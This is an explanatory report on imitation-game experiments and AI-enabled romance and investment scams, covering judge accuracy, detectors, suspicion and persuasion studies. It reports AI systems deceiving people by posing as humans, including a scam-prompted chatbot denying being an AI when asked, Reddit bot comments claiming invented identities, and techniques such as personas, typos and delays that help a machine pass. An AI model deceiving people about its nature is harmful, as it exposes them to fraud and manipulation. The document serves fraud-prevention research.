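Practice may help only when judges learn whether they were right. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, asked 50 students to read 50 conversations each and say whether the hidden contestant was a person or a machine. The students received no feedback until the end and did not improve as they went. Their estimates of their accuracy were unrelated to how well they had done. Jones and Bergen propose future experiments that recruit experts in AI or psychology, pay judges for accuracy, or let them practise with feedback.

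### Questions that work and cues that mislead

Most of the San Diego judges behaved as people do when they meet a stranger. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things like feelings, opinions or experiences in half. Only 12% of games included the kind of knowledge or reasoning test that Turing imagined.

Judges who said something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions were the most accurate. Few judges did either, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether the tactics worked or whether skilful judges happened to choose them. Someone hoping for a relationship is unlikely to test the other party by typing nonsense, so even a reliable tactic might protect few victims.

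Questions about human experiences were among those associated with the most accurate verdicts in the 2023 experiment, but among the least effective in the 2026 paper. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, which makes it easy for them to imitate human answers. The two experiments also used different formats, so better models may not fully explain the change.

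Ignorance was a more useful sign. Judges tended to be right when they chose a contestant because that person didn't know something, or when they paid attention to how directly the contestants handled questions. A prompt can weaken the first cue by telling the model to say it doesn't know things.

The Finnish experiment shows that a plausible cue can badly mislead judges. Segersven and Henttonen grouped the judges' 178 round-by-round verdicts by the main reason given and calculated the identification ratio for each reason. A negative ratio means that judges were mostly wrong.

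| Basis of the verdict | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| What language models can and can't do | 24 | 0.29 |
| Memories, feelings, tastes and experiences | 73 | 0.14 |
| Access to the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Language and style | 58 | −0.35 |

In 23 of these verdicts, the judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. The model's prompt called for everyday expressions and incomplete sentences, the same style these judges associated with humans. The two researchers agreed only moderately when they sorted the verdicts independently, so the categories are somewhat subjective. The count for colloquial language is more reliable because the judges mentioned it explicitly.

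In imitation games between people, language has consistently been the best clue, because outsiders struggle to write as a group's members do. A judge who had learned from human impostors would therefore be especially easy for a fluent chatbot to fool. Someone who has dealt with human scammers for years may have the same problem if they have learned to look for clumsy English.

Judges who relied on personal experiences did better than those who relied on style, but they ended the game less confident.

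### Reading a conversation instead of taking part

Relatives, bank employees and investigators usually see a scam conversation only after it has ended. Many studies of how well people detect AI writing also use finished text, so it matters whether readers do as well as people who can ask questions. In theory, readers should do worse, because they can't follow up on a suspicious answer and often don't know how long each reply took.

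An earlier experiment seemed to confirm this. In *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues found that readers were about 16 percentage points less accurate than questioners, but the two groups came from different populations. *Judging the Judges* corrected this by recruiting both from the same body of students over the same period. In 616 two-player games, 111 students took part as questioners or honest players. The 50 readers then judged transcripts of those games.

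The questioners were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%. The difference was not significant, although the paper's statistics are compatible with questioners having an advantage of up to about 13 percentage points. The two groups recognised people about equally well, but questioners caught 60% of the machines and readers 53%. Readers judged the most successful version of GPT-4o to be human 84% of the time, more often than they judged real people to be human.

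Readers may have done nearly as well as the questioners because the questioners made poor use of their chance to ask questions. Someone who asks a stranger about the weather learns little more than a person who later reads the answer. A skilled questioner might have a much larger advantage over a reader, but these experiments didn't test that.

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) included 1,916 human judges, some who read chat messages and some who asked the questions themselves. According to a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026, *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*), people who read chat messages recognised 66% of the human ones and only 47% of the machine ones. Judges who could question a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo themselves identified them correctly in all ten conversations.

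This is weaker support for live questioning than it looks, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal to answer certain questions gave it away, and its typing speed and message length provided further clues. The researchers repeated the live test with Llama 3 70B after switching off its safety restrictions, and in 188 trials the judges were no longer always right. Much of their earlier success probably came from GPT-3.5 Turbo's poor disguise. Results from people who read AI text are therefore a reasonable first guess at how casual questioners would do, but a poor guide to what a determined questioner could achieve.

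### Machines as judges

A program can also act as the judge. Banks and dating sites might want one, since they could not pay people to read every conversation.

*Judging the Judges* found GPT-4o significantly worse at this than either group of students. Newer models have overtaken people, at least on transcripts. *Inverse Turing Bench* gave various programs 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute San Diego games and asked which of each pair involved two people. The original human judges had been right in 55% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% and GPT-5.5 in 76%, but their success depended on the machine player's prompt:

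| Judge | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Original human judges | 69% | 40% |

The persona fooled language models much as it fooled people, but it had little effect on GPTZero, a commercial detector that was right in 89% of pairs. GPTZero checks for statistical patterns in word choice, such as how easily a language model could have predicted each word. The persona changed the machine's tone but apparently left enough of those patterns for GPTZero to detect. GPTZero did poorly against ELIZA, at 59%, because ELIZA's scripted replies lack these patterns. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time.

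The 89% figure is too optimistic for detecting fraud. GPTZero achieved it by choosing which of two conversations involved a machine. When it classified the contestant in a single conversation, its accuracy was 77%. Suppose a dating site has 10,000 conversations, 100 of them with machines, and the detector is right 77% of the time about both people and machines. It would flag 77 machines and 2,277 people, so only about 3% of its warnings would be correct. The San Diego judges were also trying to expose the machine, so an ordinary chat may contain fewer clues than theirs did.

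The judging models were newer than the machines they judged, and their training data may have included similar text. They might be less likely to detect a scammer who uses a recent model.

*When machines judge humanness* used seven language models as judges, including ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each test, one model asked a hidden contestant up to ten questions and then gave a verdict. Of the 238 tests, 98 had a machine contestant, according to Agarwal (2026) in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*. The judges identified the machine in only three of those 98, a deception rate of about 97%.

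Müller (2026) reports in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* that the judges caught three machine players, or 6.1% of those given minimal instructions. They caught none of the players whose prompt asked for a consistent personality, short answers and occasional small mistakes.

The model judges seem to have leaned towards answering "human" whoever they were talking to, which would inflate the deception rate. But they also got the difference between people and machines wrong, rating machines as more likely to be human (88% on average) than real people (78%). The human contestants were 20 members of the research group, so other people might have seemed more or less human.

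The judges decided mainly by whether the contestant's personality and emotions seemed authentic, as many people do. When they did catch a machine, the main clue was that its answers were noticeably structured and uniform.

AI judges are sometimes less accurate than people, even on finished conversations. In the spoken dialogues of *Human or Machine?*, nine AI judges averaged 45% accuracy and the best reached 63%, compared with 73% for people.

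### Choosing judges for a test of fraud

A panel of laypeople shows how often a deception succeeds if they resemble the people the scammer will contact. The choice of judges can change the result. A safety tester who used only the San Diego students might have concluded that LLaMA with its persona was an imperfect impostor. With only the paid online participants, the tester would have found that judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. For romance-baiting, adults from dating and messaging apps would be better judges than undergraduates.

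An average deception rate doesn't show whether some people are more at risk than others. If a machine deceives 20% of judges, it may fool everyone one time in five, or the same fifth of people every time. The second case is worse, because a scammer can concentrate on those who never become suspicious. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to let each judge play several games against similar machines.

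Using experts as judges tests whether anyone can detect the machine at all. If lay judges do no better than chance but experts are right 90% of the time, the conversation contains clues that most people miss, and training or software might help them. If experts also do no better than chance, advice on how to spot a chatbot is probably useless, and people need other protections, such as delays on large payments or a meeting in person.

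Success by experts is more informative than failure because it proves that detection is possible, whereas failure shows only that those experts could not do it with the questions they chose. GPTZero also showed that detection is possible from the text alone, since it was right about the San Diego transcripts far more often than the people who had held the conversations.

To find expert judges, an experimenter would have to take the top scorers from an ordinary experiment, test them again in new games, and keep only those who continued to do well. The second test is needed because if 158 people each guessed four times, about ten would be right every time by luck. A job title or a claim to know about AI may not be enough to identify an expert, because knowledge is only weakly linked to accuracy.

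None of the experiments described here recruited past victims, bank staff or fraud investigators as judges. Past victims on a lay panel may be much more careful than they were before they were scammed, and a scammer usually needs people who haven't yet learned to be careful. People of similar age and habits who have never lost money to a scam would be a useful comparison.

Bank employees rarely talk to the scammer, but when they question a suspicious transfer, they may see part of the conversation on the customer's phone. A realistic test would therefore have them read an excerpt and decide quickly. It should also include excerpts from genuine relationships, because an employee who suspects everyone will stop every scam but also many honest payments.

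An investigator can read the whole conversation, run it through a detector and perhaps pose as a new target to ask questions. A test with investigators should allow all of this, because it is meant to find the limit of detection. It could also include judges who know the life the scammer claims to lead. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier game about rock climbing in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not produce convincing answers about fear or the discipline of training. An offshore engineer might notice similar gaps in a scammer who claims to work on an oil rig, even without special knowledge of chatbots.

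## Judges who know there is a machine, and targets who do not

The largest difference between the game and a scam is that the judges know there is a machine to find, however closely they resemble a scammer's targets. In the San Diego games reported in the preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen told participants that they would meet people and AI systems and that the judge had to work out which was which. A scammer's target gets no such warning and has no honest contestant to consult.

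### Why the same clue convinces a judge but not a target

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much the warning matters. It works most simply with odds:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × how many times likelier the clue is from a machine than from a person

A judge and a target can both reason correctly about the same message and reach different conclusions, because they start with different odds that the writer is a machine. Suppose that machines answer a sad story with a neat paragraph of sympathy five times as often as people do. A judge who starts with even odds now has odds of 5 to 1, so the suspicion rises from 50% to 83%. A target might assume that one stranger in 100 is a machine, which means odds of 1 to 99. After the same message, the target's odds are 5 to 99, or about 5%.

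| Suspicion at the start | After one such clue | After three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 99% |
| 10% | 36% | 93% |
| 1% | 5% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 11% |

The last column is accurate only if each clue adds independent evidence. Real clues often overlap. For example, perfect grammar and a polite tone may both come from the same training. A target would therefore usually need more than three clues.

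The judge can also learn from the human player. If the judge puts the odds that one contestant is the machine at 5 to 1, and the other then does something five times likelier from a person than from a machine, the odds rise to 25 to 1, or 96%. This helps only if the real person seems human. When GPT-4.5 played with its persona in San Diego, the comparison probably misled judges, because they picked the machine as the human in 73% of games.

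A target can reasonably ignore a single clue, because most of the strangers who show it will be people, just as most of a detector's warnings on a dating site would be about people. The 1% starting suspicion is only an illustration, and the true share of machines will differ between a dating site and a bank's help page. As machines become more common in a place, visitors there should start with more suspicion.

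### Belief as the default

The calculation assumes that the target at least considers that they might be talking to a machine. In *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014), the communication researcher Timothy Levine introduced the theory that people normally don't consider whether they are being deceived, and believe others unless something triggers suspicion. The trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, odd behaviour, a statement the listener knows to be false, or a warning from a third party. An experimenter who tells judges that one contestant is a machine gives them a trigger before the conversation begins.

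In *When to believe lies*, an article for the website IAI, Levine calls checking every incoming statement "an unthinkable burden". He thinks believing others by default is useful because most communication is honest, although it leaves people open to the occasional liar.

The supporting evidence comes from experiments in which people hear statements and judge whether each is true or false. They do only slightly better than chance, and training improves their accuracy modestly. They lean towards answering "true" even though the experimenter has already raised the possibility of lying, so people whom nobody has alerted would presumably be more trusting still. But this is indirect evidence for a default, because someone asked to judge whether a statement is a lie is no longer in the state the theory describes.

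Some psychologists explain the tendency to judge statements true as an informed guess rather than a default. In their view, people who lack good clues guess "true" because most statements are true. A public warning that a dating site is full of chatbots should then make people more careful, since they guess from what they know. If Levine is right that belief is the default, the same warning may do little good unless something in a particular conversation brings it to mind. Both explanations predict that an unwarned target will miss clues that a judge would use.

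Levine developed the theory for lies between people. In *Automated Trust* (2026), he applies it to AI and misinformation, and argues that people do not consider whether information is accurate unless something prompts them to. Assuming that a stranger is human is slightly different, because people seldom say that they are human and the target usually has no claim to doubt. The default seems likely to be at least as strong here, but this has to be tested with people who don't expect a machine.

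### Seven days on WhatsApp

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) ran such a test as part of a study of romance-baiting that also included interviews with scam workers. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks for what they described as research on how people form relationships online. Each volunteer was to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers said that both partners were people, but one was a language model.

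Of the 32 volunteers who enrolled, 10 withdrew and 22 finished. The 22 lived in 12 countries, and most had a university degree. They could send only text, with no links, pictures, voice notes or calls.

The human partners came from the same university and chatted as part of their regular work, after six hours of training. The human and machine partners both worked from a seven-day agenda based on scammers' playbooks and had similar invented characters of the opposite sex to the volunteer. The relationship stayed platonic. This design resembles Turing's control because a person and a machine play similar false roles for the same people.

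The machine needed a lot of supporting software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages, while GPT-4o summarised each day's chat and took over during outages. Every morning the software built a new prompt from the character's life story, the day's agenda, summaries of earlier days and the last 20 messages. It broke long replies into short bursts, added small typing errors and waited, sometimes for minutes, before sending them. If a volunteer went quiet, the software used another model to check whether a friendly message would be welcome. The character also went offline at night.

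The male character, Jairam, was a 31-year-old freelance software engineer from Mumbai, and the female character, Ananya, was a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi. The first three days covered small talk, food, hobbies and work. On the fourth day, the character had a fever and wrote very short messages to win sympathy. On the fifth, Jairam or Ananya mentioned helping a friend improve an app, and on the seventh asked the volunteer to install it. The human partner also recommended an app on the last day. Both apps were harmless, and the request stood in for the fake investment platform of a real scam.

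Volunteers then rated each partner on statements such as "I felt a sense of connection during my online conversations" with that person. The machine scored higher than the human partners on overall trust (p = 0.007), emotional trust (p = 0.004) and connection (p = 0.020). It also scored higher, but not significantly, on reliability (p = 0.076) and on a scale of trust in online contacts (p = 0.085). Volunteers sent the machine 70% to 80% of their messages. The machine persuaded 46% of them to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partners.

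### A failed imitation game and a successful deception

After the ratings, the researchers told the volunteers that one partner had been an AI and asked them to say which. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly.

Scored as an imitation game, this result is a deception rate of 9%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 28%. The machine would fail even by Turing's forecast of 30%. Yet during the week it had won more trust than a person and persuaded more than twice as many volunteers to do what it asked. A safety tester who saw only the final verdicts might have concluded that the machine was too easy to recognise to be much use to a scammer.

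Gressel and colleagues think hindsight bias is the most plausible explanation. Once the volunteers knew an AI had been present, they probably reinterpreted oddities they had overlooked or explained away. The researchers compare this to scam victims who recognise the warning signs only after they learn of the fraud.

This is probably right about the reinterpretation, but hindsight bias is a misleading name for it. The term normally means overestimating how predictable something was after learning how it turned out, and these volunteers did not yet know which partner was the machine. A false feeling of having known all along could have made them more confident, but it could not have led 20 of 22 to the right partner. Guessing would produce a result at least that good about once in 16,500 experiments, so the conversations must have contained real clues, or something else pointed to the answer.

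Bayes' rule can explain the result without assuming any bias. Once the volunteers were told that one of their two partners was a machine, each partner had a 50% chance of being it. Evidence ten times more likely if the machine was Jairam than if it was the other partner would then make a volunteer about 91% sure it was Jairam, which matches the share who were right. For someone who began the week with a 1% suspicion of Jairam, equally strong evidence would raise it to only 9%. The announcement also let the volunteers compare the two partners knowing that one was human.

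The researchers' wording may also have helped volunteers identify the machine. Just after volunteers had rated how much they trusted each partner, the researchers described one as "an AI designed to build trust". Anyone who had noticed that one partner was unusually warm could have taken this description as a hint. The human partners may also have revealed that they were real by mentioning life at the university. The 9% therefore doesn't exactly measure how the machine would do in a proper game. Judges who knew about the machine from the start could have asked harder questions, though these volunteers had a week of messages to look back on.

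The evidence that the volunteers were deceived during the week is also less direct than it appears. Nobody asked them before the announcement whether they thought both partners were human. Some said afterwards that they had briefly doubted that the machine was a person, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them had decided that it was. The researchers don't say how many had doubts. A volunteer could also have suspected a machine and still enjoyed the chats or installed a harmless app, so high trust and compliance don't prove that volunteers believed their partner was human.

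### How strong the comparison is

The researchers describe the difference in compliance as significant, but the percentages are not enough to confirm this. With 22 volunteers, 46% and 18% correspond to about 10 and 4 people. Each volunteer received both requests, so the right test compares the number who installed only the machine's app with the number who installed only the human partner's. Volunteers who installed both or neither provide no evidence about which partner was more persuasive.

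The published totals do not show how many people installed both. An exact version of the test gives a different p-value for each possibility:

| Installed both apps | Only the machine's | Only the human's | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The difference is significant at the usual 0.05 level only if everyone who did what the human partner asked also did what the machine asked. That is possible, since some people agree to most requests, but a single exception would raise the p-value above 0.05. The result for overall trust is stronger.

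The two requests also differed, because the machine recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app under another pretext. Some volunteers may have had more use for one app than the other. The experimenters should have swapped the apps between the machine and the human partners for half of the volunteers, to cancel out any difference in the apps' appeal.

The human partners were amateurs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that these partners lacked a scammer's months of practice and the pressure of forced labour, and that real operators would probably do better. They also suggest that the machine did well partly because it constantly sought conversation, which a practised scammer might do too. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can do at least as well as briefly trained beginners, but not that it can replace a professional.

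The researchers argue that a university sample makes the result more worrying, because these volunteers were probably better with technology than a typical victim. But knowledge of language models made little consistent difference to judges in the imitation games, which weakens this argument. The setting may matter more. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, and a university had in effect vouched that they were human. This assurance, which real targets lack, gave the volunteers even less reason to suspect a machine, and they may also have assumed that any app a partner recommended was safe.

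Nearly a third of those who enrolled dropped out. The researchers attributed this to lack of time or interest, but if people who found the machine odd were more likely to lose interest, the results overstate how well it passes as a person. The daily minimum of 15 minutes also kept the remaining participants in conversations that a bored or uneasy target would have left.

### Covert tests outside the laboratory

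The best-known covert test took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted comments written by language models there under invented names. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reported that these comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, and that users never raised the concern that AI had written the researchers' comments.

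Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analysed the 1,532 comments that became public. Of these, 43% included a first-person claim to an identity or experience. The forum's moderators gave examples, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, in their announcement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *META* (2025).

The users' silence is weaker evidence than it seems. The moderators had to explain that the forum's Rule 3 would not stop people from discussing these fake accounts, which implies that the rule normally discourages such accusations. A reader who suspected a bot may also have moved on without saying so. And users had little conversation to judge, because the 1,532 comments were spread across 1,515 discussions, about one in each.

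By the time the moderators announced the experiment, Reddit had removed all but 13 of the 30 or so accounts for breaking its terms of service. Its chief legal officer said the company had detected "many of these fake accounts", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Reddit can see how an account behaves across the whole site, while a user normally sees one comment at a time.

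The same officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university told reporters that the results would not be published. The volunteers in the WhatsApp experiment had at least agreed to join a study, and the researchers explained the deception at the end. A fully covert test offers neither protection, which is a good reason for such tests to be rare.

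Other researchers have avoided part of this problem by deceiving suspected criminals. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 pose as a customer on Telegram and contact sellers of sexual video chats. Of 53 sellers, 15 never replied, 8 broke off the conversation and 30 gave payment details. The team counted those 30 as wins in the imitation game, a success rate of 57% among all the sellers and 79% among those who replied.

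The researchers measured whether sellers would do business with the machine, which is a poor guide to what the sellers believed, because a seller can send payment details to anyone who might pay without thinking about whether the customer is human. The researchers assumed that the eight sellers who broke off the conversation had recognised a bot, although none of them said so. A typical conversation lasted only three rounds, and the researchers checked each message before sending it.

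*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated a much larger operation in which ChatGPT posed as a victim and wrote to 2,638 email addresses that scammers had used. About half of the addresses produced a reply, and 466 led to details of an account for receiving stolen money. Half of the conversations that followed had at least nine messages. Again, nobody recorded whether the scammers suspected a machine, and a scammer looking for one victim among 50 people may answer everyone. Human operators approved every message and rewrote some of them during the last part of the trial.

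People seem to notice a poor imitation even when nobody has warned them that they might be talking to a machine. In *Beyond the Prank* (2026), a study of volunteers who waste phone scammers' time, one volunteer said that scammers "catch on very quickly" to a bot that plays recorded replies. This is only one person's impression.

### Measuring suspicion without causing it

Asking people whether they suspect a machine gives them the idea, so the timing of the question matters. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), researchers had people talk to AI agents on video calls without identifying the agents as AI at the start. Afterwards they asked participants how long it had taken them to realise they were talking to an AI agent. Answers ranged from less than ten seconds to never. Some of those who had realised said the voice, the body language or the structured sentences gave the agent away.

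This question risks hindsight bias because it reveals the answer. Someone who felt vaguely uneasy during the call may later remember recognising a machine. A better method would start with an open question about the partner, then ask whether anything had seemed strange, and mention AI only at the end. If the experimenter also warned a random half of the participants before the first message, comparing the two groups would show the warning's effect. None of the experiments described here did this.

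One survey gives a rough idea of how many people have been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute asked 503 people, chosen to represent the UK population, if this had ever happened to them, and about 63% said it had. Most of the experiences they described came from customer service, and very few involved fraud or impersonation.

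The researchers suggest that fraud is rarer in everyday life, which is surely part of the reason. But the survey could count only the occasions when people had doubts, so someone who chatted with a machine for a month without suspecting it would have nothing to report. People also have good reason to expect a chatbot on a company's website, so they start out more suspicious there than on a dating app.

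Suspicion also falls on real people. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) examined records from Botometer, a tool for checking whether a Twitter account is automated. People mostly checked ordinary, long-established accounts that posted about politics in English, and paid less attention to new ones. The checked accounts were more likely than similar accounts to go silent later, so the suspicions may have had some basis, although accounts go silent for many reasons. The records cover only people suspicious enough to look for a tool.

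### What happens when a target asks

A target who becomes suspicious still has to find out whether the other party is a machine. *RealityTest* showed 784 people from 49 countries the end of an imaginary conversation and asked what they would say next to learn whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions about this. Another 18% were questions about the other party's life, 11% were tasks such as a video call, and 3% were tricks such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. The remaining 37% contained no clear test, although some of the people who wrote them had misunderstood the task or would have ended the conversation.

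Direct questions were least common in the scenarios that involved deception. The researchers suggest that people in the dating scenarios may have worried about offending a real match. A judge in the imitation game has no such worry, because everyone has agreed to the questioning.

Asking a chatbot directly whether it is an AI may not help anyway. When the researchers asked 17 language models these questions in text, the models admitted to being an AI in 8% to 92% of answers, depending on the model. After one instruction to conceal it was added, even the best models admitted it in less than 30% of answers. Gressel and colleagues asked three models running their scam prompt five such questions, 20 times each, and the models did not admit it in any of the 300 answers.

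One of their volunteers became suspicious because Jairam's replies were so kind, and asked whether he was using AI to write them. He said he was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed him.

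## Whether passing as a person makes people comply

Believing that a machine is a person is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing what it asks. A high deception rate therefore indicates a risk of fraud only to the extent that this belief makes people more likely to pay.

### Four possible outcomes

In experiments, some people complied and others did not, both among those who believed they were talking to a person and among those who didn't. In the WhatsApp experiment by Gressel and colleagues, nearly all 22 volunteers thought the machine was a person, but only about 10 installed its app.

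People also comply with machines they recognise as machines. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had a chatbot ask for charity donations, and roughly two in five of the people who thought it was a bot gave money. Others refuse once they know. In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls and found that a chatbot lost about four-fifths of its sales when it disclosed that it was a chatbot.

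A simple formula connects these outcomes:

compliance = *b* × *u* + (1 − *b*) × *v*

Here *b* is the share of targets who take the machine for a person, *u* is the share who comply when they believe this, and *v* is the share who comply when they know it is a machine. Passing as a person is necessary for a scam if *v* is zero, sufficient if *u* is 100%, and otherwise only helpful if *u* is larger than *v*. Suppose 10% of targets would send money to a person and 2% would send it to a machine. If half of them take the machine for a person, 6% send money, and if all of them do, 10% send it. If *u* and *v* are equal, passing as a person does not change the share who comply.

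A deception rate is at best an estimate of *b*. The other two numbers have to come from experiments in which researchers vary what people believe about the other party and then ask them for something.

### Experiments with real money

Shi and colleagues recruited 790 people online and had a chatbot called Jessie ask them to give part of their $2 fee to the charity Save the Children. Participants saw either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)", assigned at random, beside every message. Overall, 45% donated, compared with 54% in an earlier experiment with human persuaders.

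The label hardly affected what people believed. Of those who saw "(bot)" at least ten times, 36% said they had talked to a human, compared with 34% of those who saw only the name. Belief predicted donations better than the label did. The regression implies that about 52% of those who thought Jessie was human donated, compared with about 41% of those who thought it was a bot.

This 11-point gap may overstate the effect of belief, because the researchers could not assign beliefs at random. When the chatbot answered well, people had more reason both to think it was human and to donate. The team also found that people who saw the plain name but suspected a bot were the least likely to donate, but that suspicion was not randomly assigned either. If suspicion was the cause, a failed disguise is worse for the persuader than an honest label.

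Luo and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they randomised disclosure. More than 6,200 customers received sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. If the customers who weren't told took the chatbot for a person, *v* was only about a fifth of *u*, and passing as a person greatly increased purchases.

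Machines also did worse than people at collecting debts for a Chinese lender. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that borrowers who spoke to an AI caller were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to repay and 18 points less likely to repay that day. They also broke more of the promises they made. The researchers suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. But the AI callers had shorter conversations and may have been less skilled, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of borrowers' beliefs about whether the caller was human. The AI system's largest improvement came in 2021, before modern chatbots.

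In a trust game, differences in conversational skill don't affect the result. One player decides whether to entrust money to another, who can return some of it or keep it. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, asked participants whether they would entrust the money if the other player decided what to return, and if ChatGPT decided on that player's behalf. Participants trusted the human 74% of the time and ChatGPT 62%. A real person received the payoff in both cases, so the gap wasn't just reluctance to give money to a machine.

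When participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT would decide, they behaved much as they did towards a person, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT often. If the same is true of scams, a chatbot only has to avoid being recognised as a machine, which is easier than convincing someone that it is human, as Turing's game requires.

The penalty for being a machine also depends on how the machine behaves. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) reports that in cooperation games with 1,152 Chinese students, AI agents that played fairly overcame the penalty, but selfish or altruistic agents did not.

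### Experiments on opinions

Experiments that try to change opinions have usually found a smaller effect of identity, or none. Gallegos and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed people AI-written messages about public policies and randomly attributed them to an AI or a human. About nine in ten participants believed the attribution. The messages shifted opinions by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Those attributed to a human shifted opinions about one point more than those attributed to an AI, with a 95% interval from just under one point less to three points more.

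Studies of conversations have had mixed results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o talked with 955 participants and argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that each of them held. It made no significant difference whether the researchers introduced GPT-4o as an AI or as an "expert". They did not say that the expert was human, but 45% of that group clearly described their partner as human, and only 21% suspected an AI.

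Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found the opposite with conspiracy theories about Covid-19. Confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points when participants thought they were debating a person and by 7 when they knew it was an AI. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral, whereas the researchers had expected the AI label to work better because a machine would seem more neutral.

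However, Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, because they doubted that their partner was human. Those who remained may have been more trusting in general. If the excluded people had not changed their minds at all, including them would have reduced the average fall from 13 points to about 9, only slightly more than the fall with the AI label. The true effect of the human label probably lies between these two estimates.

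Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether it matters more to disclose that a chatbot is a machine or to disclose its purpose. A chatbot tried to persuade 1,500 British adults to support a policy. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label alone, and 6.3 with the label and instructions.

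The label could hardly have worked as a warning, because 98% to 99% of participants in every group recognised the chatbot as an AI. So this experiment can't show what effect a successful disguise would have had. But it does show that people can still be open to persuasion when they know they are talking to a machine, and that learning the machine's purpose makes them more resistant. A scammer may therefore gain more from hiding a chatbot's purpose than from hiding that it is an AI.

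These results are compatible with the much larger effect in the sales calls. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required people to complete two rounds of conversation before they could continue with a paid survey, while customers in the sales calls could hang up. Passing as a person may matter more for keeping a stranger in the conversation than for persuading one who is already listening to an argument. The debt-collection calls don't fully fit this explanation, since borrowers were no more likely to hang up on an AI than on a person within the first ten seconds.

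Changing an opinion also costs nothing, so a small effect on opinions doesn't rule out a large one on payments.

### The machine that raised more than canvassers

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured payments directly. They gave each participant a £1 bonus. Some participants had a text conversation about donating to Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

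The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. Neither effect was detectable when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, but a scammer may need only one payment.

The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, or ask them which they thought it was. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of *b* and cannot show whether Claude succeeded because people took it for a person. It does show that a machine can raise more money than professionals without anyone claiming it is human.

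The team's other experiments, on political opinions, suggest that the machine's advantage had little to do with seeming human. The AI changed more minds than the champion debaters among its opponents did, though a judge in Turing's game would recognise it as a machine almost at once. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

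Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Participants rated it 7.5 points more humanlike on a 100-point scale, but its effect on their opinions fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Because the restrictions made the AI both more humanlike and less informative, the result doesn't show that seeming human makes a machine less persuasive. But any gain from seeming more human did not make up for the lost information.

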